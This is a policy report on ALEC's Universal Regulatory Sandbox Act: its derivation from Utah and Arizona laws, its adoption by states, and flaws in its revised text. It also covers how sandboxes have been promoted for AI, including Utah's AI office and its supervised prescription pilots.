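# ALEC's Universal Regulatory Sandbox Act and its use for state AI sandboxes

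## From Arizona's financial sandbox to universal sandboxes in the states, 2018–2026

The Universal Regulatory Sandbox Act is a model act, a template that legislators can fill in and introduce in their own state. It is published by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a United States association of state legislators and private-sector members. A state that passes such a law can suspend some of its own rules, usually for a year or two, for a business that wants to try a new product on paying customers. At least five states have laws of this kind: Arizona, Utah, Kentucky, Missouri and Kansas. ALEC took most of its wording from Utah's law, which is older. More recently, ALEC and its allies have recommended sandboxes for testing AI products.

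A regulatory sandbox is a programme that lets a business test a product on real customers for a limited time while the state does not enforce specified rules against it. The term comes from software, where a sandbox is an isolated environment for testing a program before release. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set up the first regulatory sandbox in 2015, according to *Regulatory Sandbox Programs*, a brief on state laws by the Virginia Division of Legislative Services. Unlike a failed test in a software sandbox, a failed test in a regulatory sandbox can harm real customers, which is why Arizona, Utah and Kansas all require participants to warn buyers before a sale. Most American sandboxes cover a single industry, usually finance or insurance. A universal sandbox, also called general or all-inclusive, takes applications from any industry.

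Supporters of sandboxes say states should waive rules temporarily, rather than simply repeal the bad ones, because nobody knows in advance which ones are bad. Rees Empey of the Libertas Institute, a Utah think tank that has promoted sandboxes in many states, gave Kansas legislators the example of drone insurance. Someone who flies a drone twice a year has little use for a standard six-month policy, but the insurance rules may assume one. Empey (2025) described a process in which the business identifies the rules that obstruct it, sells under a temporary waiver and reports what happens, which gives the legislature evidence for changing or keeping the rules. In FOX 13 News' *Regulatory sandbox bill would let Utah startups avoid regulations*, Representative Cory Maloy, the sponsor of Utah's law, said he wanted to free new companies from certain rules and get lawmakers to change the rules that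 obstruct them. States also use sandboxes to attract companies. The Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Arizona Becomes First State in U.S. to Offer Fintech Regulatory Sandbox* said that working through one state's financial rules took several months and tens of thousands of dollars, and the attorney general hoped the programme would draw investment.

### How ALEC makes a model act

ALEC is a tax-exempt non-profit governed by a board of state legislators. Businesses can join, and ALEC's *Essential Policy Solutions for 2025* (2024) invites tax-deductible support from individuals, foundations, companies and associations. ALEC describes itself as nonpartisan and committed to limited government, free markets and federalism.

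ALEC's task forces, each responsible for a policy area, consider drafts, and the board then approves them, as it did with the slate in *Commerce, Insurance and Economic Development*, ALEC's account of a December 2021 meeting. Outside groups can also write drafts. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, reported in *Taxing Bias* (2025) that ALEC's public and private members had voted to adopt a bill it had written on the taxation of AI. Close to 500 state lawmakers attended ALEC's annual meeting that year. ALEC (2026) counted 74 model policies approved at its 2026 annual meeting, ten of them renewals, in a library of more than 1,000. Most of these templates probably get little attention, but ALEC has pushed the sandbox act, which was on the short list of policies recommended to legislators for 2025.

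### Before the model act: Arizona and Utah

Arizona's House Bill 2434 of 2018 created the first state sandbox, which covers only financial products. Attorney General Mark Brnovich had called for a sandbox in a newspaper article the year before, and his office drafted the bill. The attorney general's office also runs the programme and, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' official summary, *HB 2434*, is the sole judge of applications. A participant gets 24 months, with a possible one-year extension, and may serve up to 10,000 consumers, or 17,500 if it shows enough capital and oversight. No single consumer loan may exceed $15,000. The programme ends on 1 July 2028.

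Other states followed with sandboxes for single industries. Utah opened one for finance in 2019 and one for insurance in 2020. The American Action Forum's *Utah Regulatory Sandbox Proposal Is First of Its Kind* identified the state's next programme, proposed in House Bill 217, as the first open to businesses in any industry. The governor signed the bill on 22 March 2021, according to Plural Policy's *H.B. 217 Regulatory Sandbox Program Amendments* (2021).

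"Regardless of industry" was a slight overstatement, because the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 217* (2021) excluded anything under the state's insurance code or securities act. Financial applicants still had the separate sandbox of 2019. A new Utah Office of Regulatory Relief, inside the governor's economic development office, could waive state statutes as well as agency regulations. The substitute text considered by the legislature did not allow waivers of taxes, fees, or any law whose suspension would stop an injured customer from seeking restitution.

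Utah also reversed Arizona's default. In Arizona, participants are exempt from the requirements that come with a licence, and the attorney general names any laws that still apply. In Utah, every law still applies except those that the participant and the office list in a written agreement. This is harder for applicants, who have to know which rules they need waived, but it leaves a clearer record of the exemptions.

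### What ALEC took from Utah

ALEC's commerce task force passed the model act at a meeting in Salt Lake City in July 2021, four months after Utah's governor signed HB 217. ALEC listed the model act together with a companion act for single industries. It has since published a revised version of this first text.

The wording of ALEC's *Universal Regulatory Sandbox Act* clearly shows that it is based on Utah's bill. Both have an advisory committee of six business representatives, three agency officials and two legislators. Their definitions of "production" are also the same, listing activities in the same order, from assembling and breeding to raising and trapping. Whoever prepared the template replaced most of the references to Utah with blanks in capital letters but missed a few, so the text still mentions the "State Tax Commission" and the "Division of Finance" from the Utah bill.

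A faulty cross-reference is even better evidence that ALEC's text was based on Utah's, because two drafters working independently would not produce it. In Utah's section on record-keeping, subsection 5(a) requires a participant to report any incident that harms a consumer, and the next clause allows the office to expel a participant that fails to report incidents "as described in Subsection (5)(a)". ALEC's version combines two earlier subsections, so the reporting duty moves up to 4(a), but the expulsion clause still refers to 5(a), which in ALEC's text covers a departing participant's final report. ALEC's version also omits Utah's definition of "offering", including its exclusion of insurance and securities.

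Some of the language is older than Utah's law. Certain federal laws require a business to hold a state licence, which a participant operating under a waiver may not have, so Utah and ALEC deem the participant licensed for the purposes of federal law. The Arizona Legislature's *Regulatory sandbox; expansion* (2022) contains nearly the same sentence. That act is later than ALEC's, but the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2731* lists only the extension beyond finance among its substantive changes, so the sentence very probably dates from 2018. ALEC's *Targeted Regulatory Sandbox Act*, the companion for single industries, follows Arizona's wording even more closely. The requirement that an applicant have a "physical or virtual" location in the state also comes from the 2018 Arizona law. Utah and ALEC did not adopt Arizona's fixed caps on customers or its reliance on the attorney general.

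### Laws passed since July 2021

Two of the laws passed after the model act revised sandbox laws that predated it. In March 2022 Utah repealed its financial and insurance sandboxes and moved both industries into the universal one, leaving only securities outside. The Utah Legislature's *Regulatory Sandbox Program Amendments* (2022) also opened the advisory committee's meetings to the public, except when members discuss confidential parts of an application. ALEC had copied Utah's closed meetings into its model act only eight months earlier. The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 91* (2023), drafted for the 2024 session, would as introduced have let the advisory committee approve or reject applications and stopped the agency that normally regulates the applicant's business from turning them down.

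Arizona extended its programme to all industries in April 2022, through House Bill 2731. The extension came after the model act but drew little or nothing from it. Legislators amended the definitions and a few other sections of the 2018 law, and kept the attorney general's role, the 24-month period and the consumer caps. They also kept the 2028 closing date, so Arizona's universal sandbox will lapse in under two years unless the legislature renews it.

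Kentucky followed in 2023 with House Bill 264. An Office of Regulatory Relief under the attorney general runs the programme, and a separate insurance sandbox continues beside it. Missouri, which had no sandbox of any kind, passed a universal one in 2024 after legislators introduced it in 2022 and 2023. It was part of a larger bill on business development, with a Regulatory Relief Office in the Department of Economic Development. Kentucky's "General Regulatory Sandbox Program" has the same title as Utah's and ALEC's, which suggests a connection, but a shared title is weak evidence that the clauses are similar and doesn't show whether any borrowing was from ALEC or from Utah.

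Kansas has the best-documented history. The Kansas Legislature's *HB 2291* (2025) records that the House passed the bill 90 to 28 and the Senate passed it 31 to 9. Governor Laura Kelly vetoed it on 3 April 2025 for reasons related to the dispute over consumer protection. On 10 April, the House voted 88 to 37 and the Senate 30 to 10 to override the veto, and the law took effect on 1 July. A Regulatory Relief Division in the attorney general's office runs the programme. The attorney general had asked for six positions costing about $808,000, but legislators allowed one full-time and one part-time employee unless they later approve more.

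Kansas waivers are much narrower than Utah's because they cover only rules and regulations, not statutes. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Supplemental Note on House Bill No. 2291* (2025) mentions relief from "state laws and rules and regulations" in its opening, but the detailed provisions it describes are narrower. An applicant lists the rules and regulations it wants waived, the written agreement covers them, and the protection from enforcement extends only to them. The note describes the bill as the House passed it, and the legislative history lists no Senate amendment, so this should hold for the law in force. A business whose obstacle is a Kansas statute can hope at most that the division will recommend a change to the legislature.

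Kansas also does not waive licensing requirements, taxes or anything under its liquor and beer laws. A House committee added the exclusions for licences and liquor, so the law does not treat a participant as licensed for federal purposes, although it does treat one as holding a certification or registration. This provision is much narrower than the clause that passed from Arizona's law to Utah's and then to ALEC's model act.

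ALEC celebrated Kansas as the fifth state with a universal sandbox and wrote that the law "resembles" its model act. Like the model act, the law gives agencies 30 days to report on an application, has the division treat silence as consent, and counts a competitor's presence in the sandbox in an applicant's favour. The bill as introduced also had the 12-month trial from ALEC's first text, which the committee lengthened to 24 months. But the Utah bill has all these features too, and Utah's allies were active in Kansas. Empey testified for the bill and described his job as taking policies from Utah to other states, while Utah's own relief office sent a neutral witness. The State Policy Network, an association of state think tanks, urges legislators to enact "Utah's model legislation". ALEC had its own connection, since the president of the Kansas Senate had been its national chair in 2024. ALEC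 and Utah's allies probably both influenced the law, but the shared wording can't be used to tell their influence apart.

### Bills that failed, stalled or remain unclear

Many attempts to create universal sandboxes have failed. A 2022 Virginia bill would have created one, along with a Department of Regulatory Innovation to run it, but the bill died in appropriations. Two Florida bills failed in 2023. In Nebraska, Senator Anna Wishart introduced a universal sandbox bill in 2022, but the state ended up with a sandbox only for insurance.

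The clearest case of a legislator using ALEC's template is in Rhode Island. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Universal Regulatory Sandbox Act* (2023) has ALEC's title, and its purpose clause repeats ALEC's phrase about businesses acting "under the observation of regulators". Representative Place and colleagues reintroduced it as the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Universal Regulatory Sandbox Act* (2025) and *Universal Regulatory Sandbox Act* (2026). All three bills would create the same new chapter of the state's laws, so the first two evidently did not pass. The third went to a House committee in January 2026.

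Ohio's existing sandbox is financial, although the Virginia brief labels it "all inclusive". The same entry describes a programme for "novel financial products and services" under the state's Division of Financial Institutions. One legislative tracker marks House Bill 176 of the 2025–26 session, a universal sandbox bill, as passed. Trackers can use that word for a bill that has cleared only one chamber, so the label alone does not show that Ohio has become the sixth state with a universal sandbox. In early 2025 Empey expected Indiana to consider a universal bill in 2026, but there is no evidence of anything further in Indiana.

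### How many businesses have taken part

Very few businesses have taken part in state sandboxes. In February 2025 Empey put the number at around thirty across the fifteen states that he counted as running a sandbox, eleven of which had sandboxes only for particular industries. His almost identical testimony of March 2025 raised the figure to around forty. Given the earlier pace, a corrected estimate seems more likely than ten admissions in four weeks. Both figures average two or three businesses per state, and neither shows how many used a universal sandbox.

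The number of states is slightly uncertain. Americans for Prosperity (2025), an advocacy group that supported the Kansas bill, counted sixteen that had experimented with sandboxes of either type, which is consistent with Empey's fifteen plus Kansas. The Virginia brief lists thirteen active programmes and treats Vermont's as closed, while Empey cited Vermont as a current host.

Empey said the numbers were low because many programmes were new. He added that some companies had approached a sandbox office and learned that they could already operate legally, which helps the company but does not add to the count of participants. That may well be true, and if so, part of the benefit comes from having an official who answers questions, even without a waiver. The low numbers are still hard to reconcile with the argument that trials give legislators evidence for reform, since thirty or forty trials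 spread over fifteen states and several industries can test only a handful of rules.

Better figures should come from the states. Utah's 2021 law requires a yearly report by 1 October covering each participant, its cost savings and the outcomes for consumers. The Kansas division must submit a similar report to its legislature by the first day of each regular session, starting in 2027.

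## How the model act works and what ALEC's revision changed

The model act exists in two versions with the same basic procedure. ALEC's revised text gives less power to the agencies that normally regulate an applicant's business and allows much longer trials. In a hypothetical example, a company has built an AI service that asks people about their car, home and income and then recommends insurance policies. The company doesn't have the licence that the state requires for this kind of advice, so it applies to a sandbox that the state has set up under the revised text.

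### Which products qualify

The sandbox is open to any "offering", which the revised text defines as a product, production method or service that includes an innovation. Software enters as a service, defined as "any commercial activity, duty, or labor performed for another person", because a product has to be tangible personal property. The definition of an offering also includes insurance services that need a licence, such as acting as an insurance consultant, so the AI adviser is eligible.

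The innovation test excludes very little. ALEC's first text required a new idea, a new technology or a new use of existing technology, and the revised text also allows an existing idea. It lists blockchain as a qualifying technology but doesn't mention AI. The revision copies most of Utah's definition of an offering but still omits the exclusion for securities, so a state that enacted the template as written would probably allow securities into its sandbox.

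### From application to agreement

Before applying, the company can ask the relief office for a consultation, and the office may help prepare the application. The company must cite each law or regulation it wants waived and describe any likely and significant harm to consumers that the law prevents. The first text required the agency to describe that harm. The company must also explain how customers would benefit, how the service differs from others in the state, what the risks are, and how it would protect customers if the trial failed. It must disclose criminal convictions and file a separate application for each offering.

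Suppose the company files a complete application on Monday, 1 March 2027. The relief office has five business days, until 8 March, to refer it to every applicable agency, in this case the state insurance department, and to publish the laws it is considering waiving. If the department receives the application on 8 March, it has 30 days, until 7 April, to send a written report that describes the harm the licensing law prevents and recommends admitting or refusing the company. If the department recommends refusal, it has to explain why even a temporary waiver could cause significant harm and how likely that harm is. If it concludes that a less restrictive rule would protect customers, it has to recommend one.

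If the department doesn't report in time, the director of the relief office must assume that it has no objection. The department can get one automatic extension, but the act is unclear about its length. One clause allows 35 days in total, ending on 12 April, and another allows five more business days, ending on 14 April. A careful agency would therefore work to the earlier date.

The advisory committee then reviews the application and the report. It considers whether the company's plan protects customers from the harms that the department identified, whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and whether some laws, such as those on fraud or disclosure, should stay in force. The committee must meet at least once a quarter if applications are waiting, but it has no deadline for deciding them. ALEC's companion act for single industries gives the department in charge 90 days to decide, unless the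 applicant agrees to more.

Suppose the committee approves the AI adviser on 1 June 2027, and that day the relief office signs an agreement with the company that lists the waived laws. The director could still have refused the application for any reason. The company would have received a written explanation but could not have appealed, because the act bars agency and judicial review of a denial. The act has no such clause for approvals, so a competitor or a consumer group might be able to challenge one under the state's ordinary administrative law.

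### What a waiver can cover

The agreement can waive only state law, and the revised text expressly requires participants with financial products to follow federal consumer-protection rules. As in Utah, the relief office can't waive taxes, fees, or any law whose suspension would prevent a harmed customer from seeking restitution. The AI company could therefore get relief from the licensing requirement, but not from a law its customers would need to recover losses from bad advice.

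The clauses on crime are harder to reconcile. Prosecutors may not bring charges under a waived law for what a participant does during the demonstration period. Yet under a second clause, which overrides the first, a participant "does not have immunity related to any criminal offense". Read literally, the second clause would allow a participant to be prosecuted for giving insurance advice without a licence in a state where that is a crime, even if the agreement had waived the licensing law. The bar on prosecution would then have almost no use. A court would more likely read the clauses together, so that the participant is protected only from charges under the waived laws. The notice that customers receive supports this reading, since it warns of prosecution under laws "that are not suspended or waived". Legislators could remove the doubt by adding those words to the immunity clause.

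### Selling under the waiver and leaving the sandbox

The AI company now has 24 months, until 1 June 2029, to sell its service to residents of the state. Before each customer signs up, the company must disclose that it has no licence, that it remains liable for losses, that the service is still in testing and may not work as intended, when the trial should end, and how to complain to the relief office. Online customers must acknowledge the notice before completing a transaction.

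The notice must also cover the risks identified in the agency's report. If the insurance department never sent a report, the notice would have no such risks to list, and the committee would have had no agency objection or findings to consider when judging the company's plan. The relief office can require further disclosures, which would provide some of the missing information.

The company reports to the relief office every quarter, including on complaints. If it files its second report on 1 December 2027, the office must pass the first two reports to the insurance department by 15 December. The department then has 30 days to recommend changes to the law. The company must also notify the office and the department of any incident that harms a customer, but the act sets no deadline. The office may remove the company immediately if the company fails to give this notice or if there is evidence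 of significant harm. The office can also end any trial at any time.

By 2 May 2029 the company must announce its exit or ask for an extension. If it leaves on 1 June, it must file a final report by 1 July on harm to customers, lawsuits and complaints, and the department again has 30 days to recommend reforms. The company may continue to fulfil its ongoing duties to customers, but the licensing law applies to it again. ALEC's companion act protects customers better because it requires a departing participant to fulfil those duties or find someone else who will.

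### The two texts compared

| | First text (2021) | Revised text (probably December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee | 11 members: six from business, three agency officials, two legislators | Nine members: four from business, three agency officials, two legislators; the director may add up to three temporary members |
| Approval | Relief office decides after hearing the committee | Committee votes; the director may still refuse |
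| Applicable agency's objection | Binding rejection on certain grounds | Recommendation |
| Demonstration period | 12 months, plus up to 12 more | 24 months, plus 12-month extensions for up to five years |
| Applications | Protected records | Open, except parts whose disclosure would harm the applicant economically |
| Committee meetings | Closed | Open, except where discussion of proprietary information could harm the applicant |
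| Public notice | Director may announce an approval | Office must publish the laws under consideration, each approval and the reasons for it |

Under the first text, an agency could block an application if the offering failed to meet federal standards. An agency that had recommended refusal could also reject the application after the relief office gave preliminary approval, if it explained why approval would create a substantial risk to public health or safety, or unreasonable costs for taxpayers. These grounds did not include financial harm to customers, so the insurance department might have been unable to block the AI adviser. The revision added financial well-being to the list but made the agency's rejection advisory.

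The new committee no longer has a built-in business majority, but the director can restore one by filling all three temporary seats from business, which would give business seven of the twelve seats. The director appoints seven of the nine permanent members and all the temporary ones. Business and temporary members may not have state or local government contracts, and a business interest can serve only one term in twelve years. Three votes can be enough to approve an application, because five of the nine permanent members make a quorum and a majority of the quorum can act for the committee.

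The revision raises the longest possible trial from two years to seven. The AI adviser could operate without a licence until June 2034, which is a long time for a temporary test, though the relief office would have to agree to each extension. The wording is poor here too, because the only procedure for requesting an extension applies before the end of the first 24 months, so it isn't clear how a participant would ask for a second one. The five-year limit on extensions makes sense only if ALEC meant to allow several.

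The revised text clearly improves openness and resolves a contradiction in the first version, which made applications subject to the state's open-records law in its opening section but then required the relief office to classify them as protected. The revision still lets the office leave a waived law out of its approval notice if that information "can reasonably be considered confidential". This is odd, because the office must already have published the laws under consideration when it received the application.

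### The date of the revision and its debt to Utah's HB 91

ALEC most probably adopted the revision at its December 2025 summit in Fort Worth. This date is an inference from the sandbox act's place in ALEC's archive of commerce policies, which seems to run from newest to oldest. The act is two places below the Protect Your Highways Act and three above the Digital Asset Banking Act of 2026. ALEC announced the highways act as one of 70 new policies, several of them amended, and files that announcement under the 2025 summit. The announcement doesn't name the sandbox act. The revision is also absent from ALEC's *Commerce, Insurance, and Economic Development Task Force Update*, which covers the July 2024 meeting, and from ALEC's July 2025 list, where the only two amendments are on reading instruction and voting.

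Much of the wording comes from an older Utah bill. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Office of Regulatory Relief Revisions* (2023), the introduced version of HB 91, had the same nine-member committee with three optional temporary members and the same changes to approval and the agency veto. Two errors in ALEC's text confirm the link, because both look like miscopies of Utah's phrase. Utah's bill says an agency may "recommend an application be rejected". ALEC's text has "commend an application be rejected" in one clause, and the next clause has no verb where the agency's power should be.

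The Libertas Institute's *HB 91* argued for removing the agencies' veto. Agencies could reject a sandbox application just as they could reject a company that approached them directly, even though the sandbox existed to waive rules that agencies had been slow to reform. Libertas also wanted agencies to recommend reforms after seeing a participant's first two quarterly reports. Many potential applicants had asked what would happen after they showed that a rule could be waived safely, and until then they had been told to lobby legislators themselves.

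Utah's senators kept the reporting duty but rejected the change to the veto. In January 2024 a committee of the Utah State Senate (2024) restored the rule that the relief office may not approve an application an agency has rejected, and required agencies to record rejections on a signed form. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Office of Regulatory Relief Revisions* (2024), a floor amendment of 1 February by the bill's Senate sponsor, Curtis Bramble, would return the power to approve applications to the relief office and the power to reject them to the agencies. The Senate passed the amended bill with no votes against, and LegiScan's *Utah Office of Regulatory Relief Revisions* (2024) records that the House accepted the changes 71 to 0 and that the governor signed the bill on 19 March. The veto is still in Utah's code as published by Counsel Stack, a legal database. An agency that uses it must also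 show that it made every reasonable effort to meet with the applicant.

ALEC's revision therefore follows a version of HB 91 that Utah never enacted. Its drafters may have preferred that version, or they may have missed the amendments, an easy mistake because Libertas's page reports unanimous passage but still describes the committee as the decision-maker. The unanimous votes are not evidence that Utah's legislators supported removing the veto. The smaller committee did become law, according to Counsel Stack's *Creation and duties of advisory committee*. The open meetings came from the Utah Legislature's 2022 amendments. The longer trials did not come from HB 91, because the Utah Legislature kept the trial period at 12 months, with one extension of up to 12 more.

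### Contradictions in the revised text

The revised text does not fully settle who decides on applications. The committee must "approve or reject" each one by majority vote, but under other clauses it advises the relief office and sends the director a recommendation. The clause that starts the 24-month period still refers to approval by the relief office. Utah's bill as introduced had the same conflict because it added the committee's new power without removing its old advisory role. The most workable reading is that an applicant needs both the committee's vote and the director's consent, but a rejected applicant or an overruled agency could argue for a different reading.

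ALEC's revision introduced a contradiction over who chairs the committee. In the first text the director chose the chair every year, and HB 91 gave that choice to the committee. The revised text makes the director the chair but, two subsections later, requires the committee to select a chair annually. A state using the template has to choose between these provisions, and the choice affects how much power the director has. A director who chairs the committee, appoints most of its members and can refuse whatever it approves has far more control than one who faces an independently elected chair.

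### Safeguards that the act leaves out

Neither version caps the number of customers, as Arizona's financial sandbox did, so the AI adviser could sign up every adult in the state. Arizona also limited each customer's total consumer loans to $50,000, according to RiskExec's *Arizona Legislative Update* (2018).

The act doesn't require a bond, liability insurance or financial reserves either. ALEC evidently knew of such safeguards, because its companion act for single industries lets the department cap the number of customers case by case and calls for evidence of applicants' liability cover and reserves. A relief office under the universal act could probably insist on similar terms, since the director can refuse any application, but the act doesn't require it to. If bad advice left thousands of people underinsured, they would have a right to restitution but could recover only what the company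 was able to pay.

The revised text also defines consumers' "health, safety, and financial well-being", which the first text left undefined. The phrase now "includes protecting against physical injury, property damage, or financial harm". The definition doesn't mention privacy or discrimination. Courts often read "includes" as introducing examples rather than a complete list, so an agency could argue that other harms count, but it would have little in the text to rely on. The definition affects which harms an agency must describe in its report and which incidents a participant must disclose. The participant offering the AI adviser would have to report that the adviser had steered a customer into a worthless policy. If the adviser leaked that customer's income data, or gave worse recommendations to people of one ethnic group, the duty to report would be clear only if someone could show a financial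 loss.

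## How the act came to be promoted for AI, 2023–2026

ALEC's commerce task force passed the universal act sixteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and neither version of the text mentions AI. ALEC's staff later linked the act to AI. *Tech innovations get tryout in regulatory sandboxes*, a March 2023 article in Route Fifty, quotes Jake Morabito, who directed ALEC's technology task force, as saying that many states start with a sandbox for one industry and then go universal, "where the new technologies like AI can be adopted". He argued that companies could try generative AI in different sectors without first getting a licence, and that legislators could use what they learned to write AI rules that didn't hurt growing businesses.

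Morabito also wanted sandboxes to be open and to have enough money to monitor the trials. ALEC's own template, then still in its original version, fell short on openness.

ALEC put the act on its short list for 2025, but that list covers every kind of policy, so the act's inclusion is weak evidence of an AI campaign. Americans for Prosperity linked the act to AI more directly. Its *AI Policy Reform Playbook* of January 2026 recommended sandboxes and referred readers to both of ALEC's sandbox acts. Yet the page on sandboxes gives no AI example and doesn't mention Utah's separate AI office. It names Utah's Office of Regulatory Relief and nine other states, most of which have sandboxes only for single industries. It omits Kansas, where Americans for Prosperity had supported the universal sandbox bill a year earlier.

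### A toolkit without the universal act

The universal act has a much smaller place in ALEC's own AI campaign. *State AI Policy Toolkit* (Morabito, 2026), published in February, offers legislators seven model policies, and the universal act is not one of them. Two of the seven deal with sexual deepfakes. Others would establish a right to use computing power, keep taxes on AI neutral and confirm that discrimination law applies to AI, and a resolution urges states to rely on existing law. Only the Model State Artificial Intelligence Act lets a state relax its rules for a particular company, through regulatory mitigation agreements. Morabito writes that these agreements "function similarly to regulatory sandboxes", and the same page links to the universal act.

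ALEC has also publicised a report by the R Street Institute and the American Consumer Institute that praised four of its AI policies, but the universal act was not among them either. The most likely reason is that the commerce task force produced the universal act, while the technology task force developed everything in the toolkit and has had its own template for relaxing AI rules since 2024.

ALEC changed neither act at its 2026 annual meeting. The three amendments it reported concerned agriculture, legislative oversight and checks on employees' immigration status. It did add a model act on AI in mental health, with a voluntary safe harbour for companies that develop their products responsibly.

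### How the Model State Artificial Intelligence Act works

ALEC's *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* creates an AI office under the attorney general. The office reviews the state's existing rules on AI, looking for barriers to remove and gaps that expose people to concrete harm. It also runs a "learning laboratory", a research programme with an agenda of AI uses to study. R Street Institute's *A Sensible Approach to State AI Policy* describes a second compulsory review, of the AI that state agencies use, but in ALEC's published text this review is optional (agencies "may" compile one).

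A company joins the laboratory by signing a participation agreement, and can then apply for relief from particular rules. It must show that it has the expertise and money to run the trial, that the benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks, that it can monitor those risks, and that the trial is suitably small. The mitigation agreement must set out the relief, the safeguards, and the limits on use, including the number, types and locations of users. Relief can mean a lower fine, time to correct a violation before the state penalizes it, or other terms fitted to the product.

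| | Universal act, revised text | Model State Artificial Intelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Advisory committee votes; director may refuse; agency only advises | AI office and the relevant agencies sign the agreement |
| What the state can relax | State laws and regulations, except taxes, fees and laws that customers need to obtain restitution | Any requirement that the agreement expressly waives or modifies; no list of exclusions |
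| For how long | 24 months, plus 12-month extensions for up to five years | 12 months, plus one extension of 12 months |
| What the state learns | Quarterly reports from participants; agencies recommend reforms | Results measured against agreed benchmarks on a chosen research agenda; annual report with proposed laws |

The AI act gives agencies back much of the power that ALEC's revision of the universal act took away. The insurance department could not stop the AI insurance adviser under the revised universal act, but under the AI act it could decline to sign. The AI act also fills several gaps in the universal act by requiring participants to prove they have financial resources and to immediately report privacy breaches and unauthorised use of data as well as harm to consumers.

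The AI act is weaker on restitution. The universal act protects a harmed customer's route to compensation, whereas the AI act lets an agreement settle "when restitution to users may be required".

The closing clause also seems inconsistent with the rest of the act. It repeals the act one year after enactment, with a possible renewal for one more year. A 12-month agreement signed six months after enactment would outlast the office meant to supervise it unless the legislature renewed the law in time.

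### What Utah's AI office has tested

ALEC took this template from Utah too. Its four-part definition of regulatory mitigation matches the one in Utah's Senate Bill 149 of 2024, which created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office is in the Department of Commerce, separate from the relief office that runs the universal sandbox, and the 2024 law does not provide for an advisory committee or a 30-day agency report. The law shows no sign of drawing on ALEC's universal act. If it was based on an earlier sandbox law, Utah's own 2021 law is the more likely source.

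Utah has since amended the law that ALEC copied. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since 6 May, dropped the wording about restitution. It also defined a mitigation agreement as one that permits the use of AI despite a law that might impede it. The office must now audit participants regularly, and it can grant two extensions, for a total of three years. It can also sign a "joint interpretation agreement", which clarifies how an existing law applies to an AI product. Such agreements should suit the companies Empey described, whose plans turn out to be legal already.

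The office signed its first agreement in December 2024 with ElizaChat, whose mental health support app schools can offer to teenagers. According to Digital Policy Alert, the company had 30 days to correct the app if it strayed into conversations that require a therapist's licence, and had to refer severe cases to trusted adults. A second agreement covered Dentacor, which makes an AI tool for reading dental X-rays.

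Doctronic's agreement went much further, allowing AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions, eventually without a physician checking each one first. The agreement began in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. In April the state medical board sent a letter urging the office to suspend it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, and the state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The pilot was still running on 1 December.

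The office has since added Legion Health and August AI, which also renew existing prescriptions, and two companies whose AI can start treatment. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Nolla Health may diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it, and Expect Fitness may screen symptoms and assign physical therapy exercises. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the office also signed contracts with two large hospital systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, in October 2026. The programme is open to AI in any regulated field, but all seven companies named here work in health care.

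Supervision of the clinical pilots loosens in stages. The Utah Department of Commerce requires a physician to review each of Legion's first 250 requests before the prescription goes out, and the AI must agree with the physician in more than 98% of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, with a threshold of 99%, before the company moves to monthly samples. For new treatments such as Nolla's, two independent physicians must approve every prescription at first, but the agreement rate needed to advance is only 95%. The threshold is lower even though the task is riskier, perhaps because physicians disagree more about treating acne than about renewing a prescription.

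These samples are large enough to catch common mistakes but too small to rule out rare, serious ones. Even if 250 cases produced no dangerous errors, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 80, at the 95% confidence level. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. The refill pilots' lists run from about 20 to about 200 medicines, so some drugs might have reached the next phase with hardly any reviewed cases, and so the office now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines. It also removed butalbital and flecainide from Doctronic's list.

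Changes to rules are the clearest results so far. The office's first research topic, AI and mental health, led to a 2025 law that limits how therapy chatbots may use personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI. On 24 November 2026 the office posted a draft clinical AI bill for the 2027 session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the bill would allow AI to act before a clinician reviews its output only under a mitigation agreement, which is a temporary exemption. Existing law limits these agreements to three years, so the bill needs to provide for systems that are still performing well when their agreements end. The legislature also has to decide whether to keep the 2024 AI act, which according to MultiState expires on 1 July 2027.

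### Texas and Delaware

Texas created its AI sandbox through House Bill 149, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's Department of Information Resources runs it with an AI council, and an applicant needs approval from the department and from any agency that regulates its activity. A trial can last up to 36 months and requires quarterly reports. The state can't waive the bill's own bans, such as the one on AI designed to encourage self-harm.

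The Texas programme is closer to the universal act than Utah's AI office is. House Bill 149 describes the programme's purpose in almost the same terms as ALEC's template, as legal protection and limited access to the market without a licence, and it has a similar bar on prosecution under waived laws. But the same language appears in the older Utah and Arizona sandbox laws, so Texas could have taken it from any of them. Texas also did the opposite of what ALEC's revision recommends for the agency's role. The programme is still in its first year, so no three-year trial could have finished yet.

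Delaware's House Joint Resolution 7 of 2025 asked the state's AI commission to work with the secretary of state on a sandbox framework for testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf with little supervision. The resolution doesn't itself waive any law, and it has no clauses on applications or waivers to compare with ALEC's, so its text shows no sign of borrowing.

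### AI products in universal sandboxes

It remains unclear whether any universal sandbox has admitted an AI product. The closest example is LawGeex, a company that sells AI-assisted contract drafting, which the Route Fifty article discusses after Morabito's case for universal sandboxes. LawGeex took part in Utah's legal services sandbox, which covers one profession and is overseen by the state supreme court. That sandbox authorised 49 of 97 applications between October 2020 and January 2023, which is decent evidence that companies will use a sandbox built for their field.

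The promotional material doesn't supply a better case. Americans for Prosperity names no AI participant in its playbook, and Morabito illustrates the Model State Artificial Intelligence Act with Utah's AI office. *Utah and Doctronic announce groundbreaking partnership for AI prescription medication renewals*, a press release of January 2026, lists Arizona among the states with AI sandboxes. This may refer to Arizona's universal sandbox, which is open to AI companies, but that doesn't mean it has admitted one. The relief office's yearly reports are the best place to check this for Utah.

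### Which rules AI companies want waived

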